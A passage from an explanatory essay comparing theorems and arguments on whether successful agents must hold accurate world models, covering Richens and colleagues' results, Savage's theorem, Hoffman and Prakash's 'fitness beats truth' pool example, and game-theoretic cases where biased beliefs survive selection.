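In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) drop that restriction and study agents that pursue long sequences of goals. The agent can always see which of finitely many states its environment is in, and each action moves the environment between states with fixed probabilities. The researchers again infer these probabilities from either-or choices. For example, an agent might choose between trying to make a lever work at most k times in 100 pulls and trying to make it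 work more than k times. If the lever works 60 per cent of the time, a competent agent will switch from the second goal to the first as k rises past about 60.

If an agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent at every goal with up to n steps, the error in a recovered probability P is at most

√[2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With P = 0.6 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.073 for goals with 101 steps and 0.023 for goals with 1,001 steps. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, the method also worked well on average for agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or choose at random. It also shows that less general agents contain enough information for the method to work.

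The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can choose optimally even when nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. The optimist in the linear example chooses effort once and gets an immediate payoff, so it would not need an accurate model to do well at that task alone.

Richens and colleagues also distinguish their result from Savage's theorem, which assigns beliefs to any agent with consistent preferences. Those beliefs may have nothing to do with the truth, and the theorem might even assign a world model to an agent that acts at random. Their own theorem assumes that the agent actually succeeds, and it recovers the true probabilities. If we assume instead that the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, the same method recovers that model, whether it is true or false.

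### Perception tuned to payoff

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and the mathematician Chetan Prakash reach nearly the opposite conclusion in an argument known as "fitness beats truth". They argue that natural selection generally favours perceptions that track payoffs over those that track the real structure of the world, even when an organism faces no opponent.

A hypothetical animal chooses between two pools and can see only two colours. The water level in each pool is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. Levels 2 and 3 are good for drinking and worth 6, while levels 1 and 4 are worth nothing. If one colour means low water (1 or 2) and the other high water (3 or 4), the colours don't help the animal choose, and it earns 3 on average. If one colour means a good level (2 or 3) and the other a bad one (1 or 4), it picks a good pool whenever there is one and earns 4.5 on average. Animals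 with the second kind of vision drive out those with the first, although they can't tell a nearly dry pool from a flooded one.

A pool that looks good to this animal does have a good level for drinking, so the animal isn't mistaken in the way the optimistic crew is. Its perception leaves out information that the other animal has. There is a choice between the two ways of perceiving because two colours can't show everything.

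The main criticism is that the argument ties perception to a single, fixed payoff. Animals use the same senses for many purposes. Suppose our animal also needs to wade across pools, for which levels 1 and 2 are worth 6, and to dive into them, for which levels 3 and 4 are worth 6. The animal that distinguishes low from high water earns 3 when it drinks and 4.5 when it wades or dives, an average of 4 if the three needs are equally frequent. The one that distinguishes good from bad drinking water earns 4.5 when it drinks but only 3 otherwise, an average of 3.5. With enough different needs, an animal does better if it perceives something closer to the world's structure, which is also the main idea behind the theorems on competent agents.

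### Where the claims conflict

The arguments rest on different premises.

| Argument | Does anyone respond to the agent's type? | Tasks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heifetz and colleagues | Yes, an opponent who sees it | One game | Some distortion survives |
| Sandroni | No | Repeated saving and investment | Accurate forecasters prosper |
| Coherence theorems | No | Bets | One utility function and one set of probabilities |
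| Richens and Everitt | No | One decision in many altered environments | An approximate causal model |
| Richens and colleagues | No | Many goals with several steps | An accurate predictive model |
| Hoffman and Prakash | No | One fixed payoff | Perceptions that track payoff |

Some of the disagreement is only a matter of degree. In the linear example with α = 1 and b = 1/2, the surviving optimists overrate α by about 5 per cent but earn only 0.4 per cent less than they could with a best reply to their rival's effort. An agent can therefore be almost fully competent and still have a noticeable bias. An approximately accurate world model can contain such errors, and solitary tasks reduce them further.

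There is a real conflict over what counts as competence. A crew with the best false belief lands 18 kilos against an accurate rival. That is 11 per cent less than the 20.25 kilos it could have landed given the three hours its rival fishes, but no other disposition would have landed more against this rival. Richens and colleagues measure success in an environment whose probabilities don't depend on who is acting in it, which corresponds to the first comparison, where the rival's hours are fixed. Selection among visible types follows the second comparison, between dispositions. We therefore can't assume that a selected agent is competent in the sense their theorem requires.

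An agent with a false model may also do well only as long as others keep responding to what it does. The firm with the illusion of control, which ignores its rival's effect on the price, makes 6 units and earns 18 euros against an accurate rival, 2 euros more than an accurate firm would. If a contract instead obliges the rival to make 6 units whatever happens, an accurate firm cuts its output to 3 units and earns 9 euros, while the firm with the illusion still makes 6 and earns nothing. If rivals are bound in this way in more than 2 out of 11 markets, accurate firms earn more on average and selection favours them.
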